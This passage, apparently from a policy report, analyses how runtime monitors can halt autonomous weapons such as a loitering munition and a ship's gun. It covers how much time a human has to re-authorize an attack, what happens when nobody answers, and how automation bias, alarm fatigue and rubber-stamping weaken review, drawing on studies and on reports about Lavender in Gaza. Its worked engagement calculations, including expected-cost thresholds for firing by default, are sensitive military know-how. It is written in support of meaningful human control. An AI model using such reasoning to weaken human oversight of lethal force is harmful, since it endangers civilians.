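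ASTM warns designers against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller. Hobbs and colleagues say it also adds parts that can fail and openings for hackers, and they advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job.

### What a monitor can verify

To verify a limit, engineers have to express it as a calculation on data they can trust. The table shows how this might work for the two example weapons.

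| Property | Check | What the guarantee relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The distance to the edge exceeds the turning distance plus a margin | Position error and wind within stated limits |
| Speed | Speed is below a maximum | A working speed sensor |
| Fuel or battery | Enough energy remains to reach the landing site with a reserve | An accurate gauge and wind estimate |
| Firing arc | The barrel points outside the forbidden directions | The barrel's angle and the positions of friendly ships |
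| Ammunition | The number of shots fired is below the limit | A correct count |
| Lawful target | No adequate calculation exists | Facts about people's conduct, and a legal judgment |

A monitor could also keep the ship's gun within its firing arc. Suppose the barrel turns at 60 degrees a second and firing stops 0.05 seconds after the command. The barrel moves three degrees in that time, too fast for any sailor to react, so the monitor must order the gun to stop firing at least three degrees before it points at a friendly ship.

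These checks still depend on their inputs, so false satellite signals could defeat even a perfectly verified position check. Engineers can at least state how much position error the check tolerates.

ASTM calls data "unassured" if nobody has shown that its source meets the required standard, and bars the monitor from relying on such data until a separate component has checked that the values are valid and consistent. For a recognition model's label, such as "enemy soldier", those checks could establish that two sensors agree, but not that the soldier is still fighting rather than trying to surrender.

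Engineers could instead verify a rule such as "attack only if the model's confidence exceeds 95 percent". The monitor would then guarantee that the weapon followed the rule, but the model can be wrong even when its confidence is that high. A learned anomaly score has the same problem. Nobody has found a function *h* that is positive for every lawful target and negative for everyone else.

Engineers are extending Simplex from control to perception, as in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which lets a machine-learning system and a safety system cooperate. This approach might help determine physical facts, such as whether an object is present. But engineers have no simple, verifiable method of recognising surrender or participation in the fighting, which they would need to determine a person's legal status the same way.

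### Whether this could replace re-authorization

The best case for letting a monitor restore permission by itself starts with Auto GCAS, which has taken control when pilots were unconscious and could not have approved anything. A monitor also needs no radio link to a human, so jamming would not keep a weapon halted. The ASTM standard already allows the monitor to return control to the complex software once the software behaves acceptably again.

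A defender could add that some targets are recognisable from their motion alone. For example, the ship's gun might fire only at objects flying straight at the ship, faster than 250 metres a second and below 50 metres. Hardly any civilian aircraft would meet all three conditions, and a monitor could check them from radar data well within the gun's 25 seconds of warning. If an odd radar return halted the gun, the monitor could lift the halt without a sailor's approval when an object met these conditions.

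This argument is strong for the gun in open water, because a sailor with seconds to decide may have little to add. But a friendly fighter making a low, fast pass could also meet the conditions. Auto GCAS can act with little risk because an unnecessary pull-up seldom hurts anyone. The gun has no similarly harmless action to fall back on when the object's identity is in doubt, so the monitor can only carry out the commander's earlier choice between two risks.

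The munition does have a fairly harmless fallback in circling, so a monitor could manage its halt well. Whether the monitor should also end the halt depends on what triggered it. If two position estimates disagreed and now match, a human adds little to the comparison, though someone might still ask whether an enemy caused the fault. If the munition halted because people were standing near the tank, the monitor could confirm that it was inside its box with plenty of battery, but neither fact would help determine whether the attack was lawful.

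### Securing the weapon while a human decides on force

These strengths and weaknesses suggest a hybrid in which the verified controller keeps the weapon safe and a person decides whether it may attack. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which give control back as soon as the danger has passed, from latched systems, which keep control until a separate condition is met. That condition can be an operator's decision after assessing the problem.

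The munition could use both. Its flight control would be unlatched, so after turning away from the edge it could resume normal steering without human approval. Its permission to attack would be latched, so only a human could restore it.

During the halt at minute 12, the switch blocks any attack command and puts the munition into its verified circle. The monitor keeps checking the battery and the distance to the edge, allowing for the position error assumed earlier (200 metres plus 100 metres a minute).

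If the circle is at least 2.4 km from every edge, the monitor can guarantee that the munition will stay inside the box for 22 minutes, which is longer than the 18 minutes left in the commander's clearance. If the circle comes within 700 metres of an edge, the guarantee lasts only five minutes. After that, the munition must switch to a more drastic fallback state, whether or not the operator has answered.

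The monitor should keep running after an approval. If the operator approved an attack on a tank outside the box, the monitor could still block the dive, provided the munition had recovered a reliable position. A recognition error after a halt could lead to an attack only if the operator also accepted it.

Designers would still have to decide which limit takes priority when two conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may save the aircraft but cross the geofence. A munition with a failing battery might be able to reach its disposal area only by leaving the box. Its designers and commander need to decide before launch whether it may do so.

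On the ship, the verified controller can block fire towards friendly vessels while a sailor decides whether to lift the halt, but it cannot stop the missile if the sailor doesn't answer in time.

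## Working out whether there is time to ask

The time budget is the number of seconds between a halt and the last moment when approval would still be useful. If a human takes longer than that to answer, the weapon's next action depends on what its commander decided beforehand.

### Calculating the time budget

For a defensive weapon, the calculation starts with how long the threat takes to fly from the point where the radar detects it to the point by which the weapon must stop it. The designer then subtracts the time the software needs to detect an anomaly and halt, and the time the weapon needs to act on an approval:

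time budget = (*D* − *S*)/*v* − *t*_halt − *t*_act

Here *D* is the threat's distance at detection, *S* is the distance by which the weapon must stop it, and *v* is its speed.

If a better radar lets the ship detect a missile at 15 km, and the gun must stop the missile by 1 km, the missile covers the 14 km between in about 47 seconds at 300 metres a second, or about 16 seconds at 900. If the software needs four seconds to confirm that the radar return is odd, and the gun needs three to fire and hit, the time budget is about 40 seconds for the slow missile and nine for the fast one. With the original ship's figures (detection at 9 km and a last useful hit at 600 metres), the budgets are 21 seconds and about two.

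A late halt leaves much less time. If the gun halts when the slow missile is only 3 km away, the sailor has under four seconds.

The loitering munition has several possible deadlines, and the earliest one determines how long the operator has to decide. Its clearance expires 18 minutes after the halt, and it may need three minutes to reach a tank on the far side of the box, so the operator has about 15 minutes. But if the tank is driving at 30 km/h towards a wood 1 km away, the tank will be out of sight in two minutes, and the dive takes ten seconds, so the operator has 110 seconds.

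### Signal delay

The request has to reach a person, and the answer has to come back. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, puts the delay for aircraft flown by satellite at 0.25 to 1 second each way. The lower figure is close to the physical limit for a satellite in geostationary orbit, because the signal has to travel up about 36,000 km and back down. Low-orbit satellites are much closer, and SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023) reports the manufacturer's statement that a low-orbit link significantly reduced the delay in early tests on a Reaper.

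Thirtyacre also tested how delay affects pilots flying by hand. In a simulator, 29 fighter pilots flew 348 dogfights with various delays between their controls and the aircraft. In fights that began at high speed, a total delay of 1.25 seconds lowered their average score by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Thirtyacre judges that this would probably lose a pilot an evenly matched fight.

Signal delay adds two seconds at most to a re-authorization request, because the operator waits for the signal only once in each direction, whereas a remote pilot in a dogfight has to make constant corrections that each arrive late. Two seconds hardly matters for the munition. If an officer ashore had to approve the ship's gun, however, the delay would use up almost a quarter of the nine-second budget, so someone on board should make that decision.

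Sending a picture can take longer than the signal delay. A two-megabyte image takes 16 seconds over a one-megabit-per-second link, and 160 seconds if jamming cuts the link to a tenth of that speed. The munition should therefore send the reason for the halt and a small picture first.

### Noticing and understanding

Much of the research on how quickly people can take over from a machine concerns drivers. Some cars drive themselves until they reach their limits, then ask the driver to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these requests. It cites an earlier analysis which found that drivers took over in 2.72 seconds on average, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A minority of drivers took much longer than the rest.

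These times end when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, which may be well before the driver understands the situation. In ten experiments from which researchers recommended a time budget, that budget left an average of six seconds after the first action. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, put 57 people in a simulator and gave them seven seconds' warning of a collision ahead. Nobody crashed, but drivers did best when they had five or six seconds left after taking control. They generally wanted more than seven seconds of total warning. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds.

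Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured understanding more directly. They showed 34 people animated traffic for one to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and say which were faster or slower. Accuracy about positions levelled off after seven to 12 seconds of viewing, while accuracy about speeds was still improving at 20.

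These results apply only roughly to weapons. A sailor's task is easier in some ways, because the sailor doesn't have to steer and the radar gives the missile's speed as a number. But drivers in an experiment know what kind of request is coming and have seen thousands of ordinary roads. A sailor would have to work out why the gun had halted, which could take longer because the rule halts weapons in unusual situations.

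Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, uses this research to argue that the law should give a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with an exclusion for time-critical defences. It cites Lu and colleagues and says extra time brings diminishing returns after about seven seconds. The results from Lu and colleagues support a longer minimum, since knowledge of positions kept improving for up to 12 seconds and knowledge of speeds for longer. The group describes five seconds as the shortest time in which judgment is possible at all. But it also argues that operators cannot properly assess a recommendation when the whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less, so a five-second minimum would do little in the fastest engagements.

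### Comparing the budget with the answer

The table combines these estimates. The times for the human answer are assumptions, and the sailor's are loosely based on the driving studies.

| Seconds | Gun, missile at 300 m/s | Gun, missile at 900 m/s | Munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the last useful hit | 47 | 16 | 1,080 |
| Confirming the anomaly | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Acting on an approval | −3 | −3 | −180 |
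| **Time budget** | **40** | **9** | **900** |
| Signals and images, both ways | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Noticing | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Understanding | 8 | 8 | 60 |
| Deciding | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| **Human answer** | **14** | **14** | **108** |
| **Time to spare** | **26** | **−5** | **792** |

The munition's operator has 13 minutes to spare, though only two seconds if the tank is heading for the wood. For the gun, whether there is time to ask depends on the missile's speed. The sailor's answer and the other delays add up to 21 seconds, so there is time to ask about any missile slower than about 670 metres a second (14,000/21). The radar would have to detect the faster missile at about 20 km to allow time to ask. That may be feasible, since a missile skimming the waves comes over a warship's horizon at roughly 28 to 46 km, but reflections from the sea can delay detection.

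The ship could also warn the sailor earlier. Some researchers have tested cars that give the driver one warning to get ready and a second to act. If the ship alerted the sailor as soon as the radar detected the missile, the sailor could start assessing it during the four seconds in which the software was still confirming the anomaly. Against the fast missile, the sailor would then be about one second late instead of five. However, sailors would also receive many alerts that turned out to need no action.

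An average answer time can be misleading because some people take much longer. If half of all answers arrive within 14 seconds, and the times follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of about half the mean, as in several of the driving studies, about 2 percent of answers would miss the 40-second budget. On the original ship, with its 21-second budget, about 21 percent would be late, even though the typical sailor has seven seconds to spare. Designers should therefore compare the budget with a slow answer, such as the slowest one in 20, rather than the average.

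Recent fighting in the Red Sea gives some idea of how quickly trained crews can act. In *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, Nieberg (2024) reported the destroyer's commander as saying that detecting such a missile, deciding whether to engage it and checking that nobody was on deck took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds". A Navy lieutenant on another destroyer, USS Gravely, told ABC 17 News, "We could have seconds, or we could have minutes." These crews expected attacks and had practised their response, but after a halt they might face a question they had never rehearsed.

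Guns usually engage much later. The Gravely's Phalanx gun destroyed a Houthi missile about 1.6 km away (Tollast, 2024, *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*). Houthi cruise missiles fly at around 1,100 km/h, so this one was probably about five seconds from the ship. The Goalkeeper gun reportedly needs 5.5 seconds, from automatic detection to destruction, against a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. A 14-second human answer would take more than twice as long as that engagement.

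### When many weapons halt at once

So far we have assumed that a person is ready to answer each request. If one disturbance halts 30 munitions and a single operator needs 20 seconds for each, the last gets its answer after 30 × 20 = 600 seconds, or ten minutes. The average wait is just over five minutes. All 30 get an answer in time if each has a 15-minute budget, but only five do if each has 110 seconds.

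Adding operators shortens the waits proportionally. It would take six operators to answer all 30 within 110 seconds. The army would have to keep all six ready and familiar with the mission, although they would have little to do on most days.

Repeated halts are worse than a single wave. If each of the 30 munitions halted again every ten minutes, the requests would take up all of one operator's time, and any random variation would create a backlog that might never clear. If requests arrive at random and the time each takes also varies randomly, they would wait three minutes on average even with an operator who is busy 90 percent of the time.

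Grouping requests can save a lot of time when they share a cause. If jamming has made position readings unreliable on all 30 munitions, the operator could decide once whether to trust the backup navigation and apply the answer to all of them. But a mistaken answer would also apply to all of them, recreating the problem Scharre described of many copies failing together. Grouping is also unsuitable for questions about particular targets, because one tank may have people near it when the next does not. The operator could settle the navigation question for the whole group and still examine each target separately.

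Answering requests in order of deadline also helps. Suppose three arrive together with 300, 45 and 25 seconds left. If the operator takes them in that order, the third gets its answer after 60 seconds, 35 seconds too late. In the reverse order, all three get answers in time. This works badly when there are too many requests, because the operator can keep turning to the most urgent one and finishing just after its deadline. The software should remove requests that nobody can answer in time and leave those weapons halted.

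### What happens if nobody answers

Under the rule as described so far, silence leaves the halt in force. The alternative is to let the weapon continue once the time budget runs out. Let *p* be the probability that the attack would be wrong, *W* the cost of a wrong attack and *M* the cost of failing to hit a real target. Continuing costs *pW* on average, and aborting costs (1 − *p*)*M*, so continuing is cheaper only if:

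*p* < *M* / (*M* + *W*)

If a commander considers an attack on civilians 100 times as bad as missing a tank, the munition should continue only when *p* is below about 1 percent. After a halt, *p* would rarely be that low. Even in the earlier example, where only 1.9 percent of halts were for real anomalies, *p* would be too high if each real anomaly meant a wrong attack. The munition should therefore abort, and the legal rule on doubtful targets also restricts this kind of trade-off.

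For the gun, assume that a missile would certainly hit the ship and kill 100 sailors, and count only lives. If the object might instead be a friendly fighter with two people aboard, the limit is 100/102, or about 98 percent, so the gun should fire unless the object is at least that likely to be the fighter. If it might be an airliner carrying 200 people, the limit falls to 33 percent. The same gun may therefore need to fire by default in open ocean during a war and hold fire by default near a civilian air route.

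If the weapon may continue when no one replies, the rule no longer requires a supervisor's approval and only gives the supervisor time to veto the attack. This matters most when operators are overloaded. In the example with 30 munitions and 110-second budgets, the other 25 would resume their attacks without anyone having reviewed them. An enemy could cause this by jamming the operators' replies.

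### Approval in advance

A commander can avoid depending on silence by approving fire in a defined emergency in advance. An order for the ship's gun might read: "Until 06:00, if the gun halts because a radar return matches no known missile, it may fire without further approval, provided the object is flying straight at the ship faster than 670 metres a second and sends no friendly identification signal."

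Crews already give broader approvals than this. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes how a Phalanx operator facing too many incoming missiles can switch the gun to an automatic mode, in which it selects targets and fires by itself. The Pentagon's directive also allows for urgent defence by not requiring senior review for some supervised weapons that protect ships and bases.

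In a statement to a group of government experts, the US government argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex exercises little judgment, and that people can also put their judgment into effect through automation (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). On this view, a commander who thinks about fast missiles for an hour before the patrol may judge better than a sailor who has nine seconds to decide.

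The objection is that a trigger is supposed to stop the weapon when events differ from what the commander expected, and someone who approves an attack in advance hasn't seen those events either. If the order had allowed the gun to fire after any halt, the rule would still have been in place but would have had no effect.

Advance approval should cover only missiles that leave a sailor too little time to answer. With the 15 km radar, those are normally the ones faster than 670 metres a second. Each approval should name a particular trigger and expire after a few hours. Some triggers, such as a friendly identification signal, should still halt the weapon. Within those limits, most of the rule still applies. The munition almost never needs advance approval, and an army that used it to lift most of the munition's halts would defeat the purpose of the rule.

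Allies may set these limits differently. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, asks whose threshold applies when two NATO members operate the same weapons network and one permits an action the other forbids. He wants each state to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the shared system enters service. If one country's radar guided another's gun, for example, the software would have to check whether both had approved the emergency order, because the two countries could not negotiate in nine seconds.

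### The argument about speed

Critics say that requiring human approval loses engagements. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, as saying that "Speed defines victory in the AI era". SecurityWeek reports his example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. He argued that a human operator might not be able to identify the target by eye, and that an automatic response would carry little risk because it would happen in space.

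By the method above, 90 seconds could well be enough time for a person to answer, depending on how long the interceptor takes to reach the missile. Michael's stronger argument is that the person might have nothing useful to add. That argument is much weaker for a tank in a town, where an operator may notice people the software has missed.

On the other side, Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Scharre's view that a human can often stay in the loop "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay". The person only has to authorise the target, since the weapon can steer itself. This is plausible for strikes on buildings, parked vehicles and slow-moving forces, where commanders often have minutes or longer, but less convincing for targets that appear briefly. If a rocket launcher fires and drives away within three minutes, the munition operator's 108-second answer would take more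 than half of that time.

The length of a battle doesn't determine how much time there is to ask, either. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) opens its case for human judgment with a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. A fight that long may include hours of waiting as well as decisions that soldiers have to make in a second.

Armed forces can also create their own shortage of time. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI could produce targets faster than people can authenticate them. This is the same queue problem, and it can arise even when no single target is urgent. If software proposes 100 targets an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all requires at least nine people. Three people could keep up only by spending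 less than two minutes on each target.

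## Making the human approval a real decision

An operator with plenty of time can still approve a halted weapon's request without checking it. If operators do this often, the halts delay wrong attacks without preventing them. Unchecked approval has at least six possible causes.

| Cause | How it might affect the loitering munition's operator |
|---|---|
| Trust in the machine | The software labels an object "tank, 97 percent", so the operator looks for a tank and sees one |
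| Repeated false alarms | The position trigger has fired needlessly 50 times, and the operator no longer believes it |
| Rarity of real problems | The operator looks for civilians in every image but stops too soon, because there are seldom any |
| Time pressure | The tank is about to disappear into a wood |
| Missing information | The screen shows the software's label but not the image behind it |
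| Incentives to approve | The commander counts destroyed tanks and demands an explanation for every refusal |

### Trust in the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, then classified ten more. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

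Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount and 16 percent among those with the most. People who had got every practice round right changed 18 percent of their answers after AI advice, while those who had got none right changed over 25 percent. Harder rounds raised the overall rate by about three percentage points. These figures measure how much the advice influenced people, and some of that influence was good because half the advice was correct.

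A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent, including trials where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

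The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. For the young members of the public, the description made little difference. This suggests a simple improvement to the munition's display. After a halt, it could show a warning that the software may be working outside the conditions in which engineers tested it.

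Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but Kahn and colleagues could not establish this. The cadets were volunteers, they did much better in the practice rounds, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. Training alone may not be enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

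An experiment on redirecting missiles came closer to the munition operator's job. The US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that crews could redirect to a new target in flight. For *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 engineering students to choose which missile to redirect, using a printed table of missiles, targets and deadlines. Each student did this once with a computer's ranking of the options and once without. Half of them also had intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

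The students decided faster with the ranking but were no more accurate overall, and they made significantly more errors when the ranking was wrong. An operator handling a halt could be in the same position, for example if the operator knows that a friendly patrol has entered the area and the munition's software does not.

None of these participants was exhausted, afraid or answerable to an impatient commander, and nobody died if they were wrong. The aircraft studies also used advice that was wrong half the time, whereas an army would presumably field a much more accurate system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate. Operators in combat might therefore defer more than the cadets did, although real stakes could make them more careful. The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice misleads people, but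 they don't show how often this would happen in a war.

### False alarms and rare problems

Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's response to an alarm that keeps proving false. In the earlier example, an operator would see about 53 false halts for every real one. After each false halt, the operator learns that the recognition software was right and the monitor that stopped it was wrong. It then becomes sensible to trust the software over the monitor, but this habit fails when the software is wrong, which is the case the rule exists to catch.

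Rare problems are easy to miss even if the operator takes every halt seriously. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

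People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything, or because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches by 60 people in which 10 or 50 percent of images contained a target, and blamed most of the misses on wandering attention. Giving operators more time may not help much, since Becker and colleagues report that a forced delay before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

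Of the 95 real anomalies in the earlier example, operators who missed 30 percent would re-authorize the weapon after about 28, and operators who missed 7 percent would do so after about seven. The actual number could be lower than 28 because operators know from the halt that something may be wrong, and perhaps where to look, while people in search experiments have to examine the whole image.

Triggers that cause fewer false halts would reduce both alarm fatigue and the tendency to miss rare problems. Operators would have more reason to believe each halt, and real problems would make up a larger share of the halts they review.

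### Why a 98 percent approval rate proves nothing by itself

A perfect operator could approve 98 percent of requests after a halt, so an approval rate that high doesn't prove that operators are rubber-stamping them. The table uses the same example, in which 95 of 5,090 halts (1.9 percent) were for real anomalies, and assumes that every real anomaly would lead to a wrong attack.

| Operator | Approval rate | Wrong attacks approved, out of 95 | Proper attacks refused, out of 4,995 |
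|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every case correctly | 98.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 95 requests at random | 98.1% | 93 | 93 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 95 | 0 |

The same approval rate would be alarming if more of the halts were warranted. If 16 in every 100 were, an operator who refused only two of those 100 requests would have approved at least 14 wrong attacks. An approval rate is therefore useful only alongside a separate estimate of how many requests the operator should have refused.

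### The reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Reports about it describe the kind of approval that a halt rule would depend on, although Lavender was not an autonomous weapon.

The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported on Lavender in April 2024, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence sources. Meyer (2024) summarises their account in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands of civilian deaths*. Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known militants, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Officers reportedly knew the system was right only about 90 percent of the time.

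+972 reported, in a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind the targets Lavender selected. One source quoted by Common Dreams reported spending "20 seconds for each target", mainly checking that the person was a man, and claimed to have "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". After approval, an assessment of the likely harm to bystanders was still required.

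The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target. In a fuller statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) added that an authorised intelligence officer must approve every target an analyst identifies, and that a commander then decides whether to strike. Under these rules, analysts may not use Lavender or a similar tool as the only basis for a target.

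Outside researchers disagree about the reports. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think the early accounts that decisions were made within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence institute, suggests that if reviews were that hurried, the likely causes were automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue.

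The IDF's two statements describe rules that require an independent examination, but they give no review times and don't prove that the examinations took place. A few anonymous officers' accounts of what they say they did can't establish how common 20-second reviews were. Records of what each analyst looked at, and for how long, would be much better evidence than the statements or the officers' accounts.

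The reported 20-second check would have been weak even if it had taken longer. If Lavender wrongly marked ten men, confirming that each was male would find none of the errors. By contrast, 20 seconds might be enough for a munition operator to compare a river bend in an image with a map.

### Measuring how much the human changes the outcome

A more direct approach is to measure how far the operator's decisions depart from the machine's. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, do this with entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that detectors use to compare several networks. For a weapon that classifies objects and lets a human make the final choice, their formula is:

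human share = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

*Z* is the outcome (attack or no attack) and *Y* is the machine's classification. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the classification is known. The human share is zero if the operator always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and one if the outcome has no connection with the classification.

Suppose the software recommends attacking in half of all cases and holding fire in the other half. If an operator departs from its advice 2 percent of the time, equally often in each direction, the share of the entropy in the operator's decisions that the advice does not explain is 0.14. If the operator departs from it 10 percent of the time, the share is 0.47.

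Douer and Meyer found that the human often contributes little to the result, even when given a large formal role. One reason is that a sensible operator relies more on a machine that is usually right. They conclude that policies of keeping a human "in the loop" are misleading, because such policies do not ensure that the human affects the result.

An operator with a low share is not necessarily careless. If the operator and the software both judge every case perfectly, they always agree and the share is zero. An operator who ignores the evidence and tosses a coin has a share of one. The formula measures only influence, so an inspector also needs to know whether the operator was right when they disagreed with the software.

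The formula is also difficult to use after halts. If every halt leads to a request to attack, *Y* never varies, and any operator who refuses even one request gets a share of one. The inspector would need to include cases in which the software recommended holding fire, or use the software's confidence levels as *Y*.

The model also assumes stable conditions and an operator who knows how reliable the machine is. Neither is likely after a halt caused by unfamiliar conditions. In the worked example, the human and the machine observe different properties of the target, such as its appearance and radio emissions. A munition operator who sees only the software's label has no such independent evidence, and so has no good basis for disagreeing with it.

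### Explaining the halt and showing the evidence

An operator needs a useful explanation of why the weapon halted. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the machine's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

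The munition's operator can't verify a message like "Anomaly score 0.97". A better message would be "The positions from satellite navigation and the motion sensors differ by 340 metres. Which of these two points on the map matches the image?" Having to choose a point also makes it harder for the operator to approve by reflex.

The display should include the original images, with enough of the surroundings to reveal a bus beside a targeted tank. It could leave out the software's recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain chose this for their next Tomahawk prototype, in which the software would list the missiles able to reach a target without ranking them. They also describe a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate computer advice did better than those without any, but pilots with wrong advice did worse. Its researchers recommended showing information instead of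 instructions unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

The Tomahawk students took longer to decide without a recommendation, but the munition's operator usually has the extra time. A sailor with nine seconds to decide could not interpret a raw radar signal, so the gun's display should reduce it to a few facts, such as the object's speed, height and heading and whether it is sending a friendly identification signal.

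### Asking for a judgment first

The software could also hide its label until the operator has recorded what the image shows. An operator who has already written "tractor" may be less willing to accept the software's label of "tank".

The aircraft experiments don't test this remedy, because all the participants answered before seeing the advice and there was no comparison group that saw it first. Some participants still abandoned correct answers for wrong advice, so answering first is not complete protection. A proper test would randomly assign operators to see the label before or after making their own judgment.

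The wording of the question matters too. Becker and colleagues describe a study in which people picked the item that most resembled a target, instead of deciding whether the image contained one. This eliminated the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. But the extra misses returned in a follow-up where people also had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. An operator asked "What here looks most like a person?" might therefore point to a surrendering soldier and then dismiss the figure as a shadow.

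If the operator's first judgment differs from the software's label, the munition could stay halted until a second person has looked. This would prevent the operator from settling the disagreement by just accepting the label. It would work for a parked tank, but there would probably be no time if the tank were driving towards a wood.

### Planting test cases

Planted cases have better experimental support. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. In 250 ordinary trials, only 10 percent of the images contained a T. For about half the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra trials among these, all containing a T, and pointed out the T after each answer. These students found more Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. For the other students, a single block of 50 extra trials, half of them containing a T, worked about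 as well.

Further experiments suggested that the extra trials helped by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback was not essential. When students had to look for two letters, the benefit depended on how often each one appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking indicated that students were drawn towards shapes like the ones they had been finding, rather than inspecting more of the image.

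*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study of seven remedies. In that study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms.

Airports already use a version of this method. Their software inserts fake images of guns or explosives into scans of passengers' bags and, when a screener flags one, shows a message that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

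An army could similarly send the munition's operators recorded scenes in which they should refuse to approve a strike, such as a school bus parked behind a tank. If it added one such scene for every nine genuine requests, the share of requests that should be refused would rise from 1.9 percent to about 12 percent, and the operators' workload would rise by about 11 percent. The scenes would have to vary, because operators who saw only buses might get better at finding buses but not at noticing other reasons to refuse, such as a white flag.

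The software must also keep test approvals from reaching any weapon, and it should identify each test as soon as the operator has answered. The ship's crew should run these tests only in drills, because a fake request during a missile attack could use up the seconds needed to answer a real one.

### Adding a second approver

If two people each miss 30 percent of real problems, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 9 percent. But their misses are unlikely to be independent if both look at the same blurred image or if the second person knows that the first has approved. Becker and colleagues report that adding a second searcher reduced misses of rare targets in one search study but not in another.

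The second approver should therefore work at a separate screen, without seeing the first person's decision, and either person's refusal should keep the weapon halted. Requiring both approvals would also stop more proper attacks. If each person needlessly refused 5 percent of requests, independently of the other, together they would refuse nearly 10 percent. The two can review a request at the same time, so the wait lasts only until the slower person answers, but the army needs twice as many operators.

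### Making refusal safe for the operator

These measures will achieve little if refusing a request damages an operator's career. Direct evidence on this is scarce, and the closest experiments concern rewards. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, but that rarity affected performance more than reward did. Small laboratory rewards are a poor guide to how operators would respond to the prospect of a promotion or a commander's anger.

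Commanders should not rank operators by how many attacks they approve, and refusing should take no more effort than approving. If an operator has to write a paragraph to refuse but only press a button to approve, a tired operator has a reason to approve. A commander may sometimes need to overrule a refusal, because the commander may know more than the operator. The record should then name the commander as the person who approved the attack.

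### What an inspector could measure

Every measure of real review can mislead, so an inspector should collect several.

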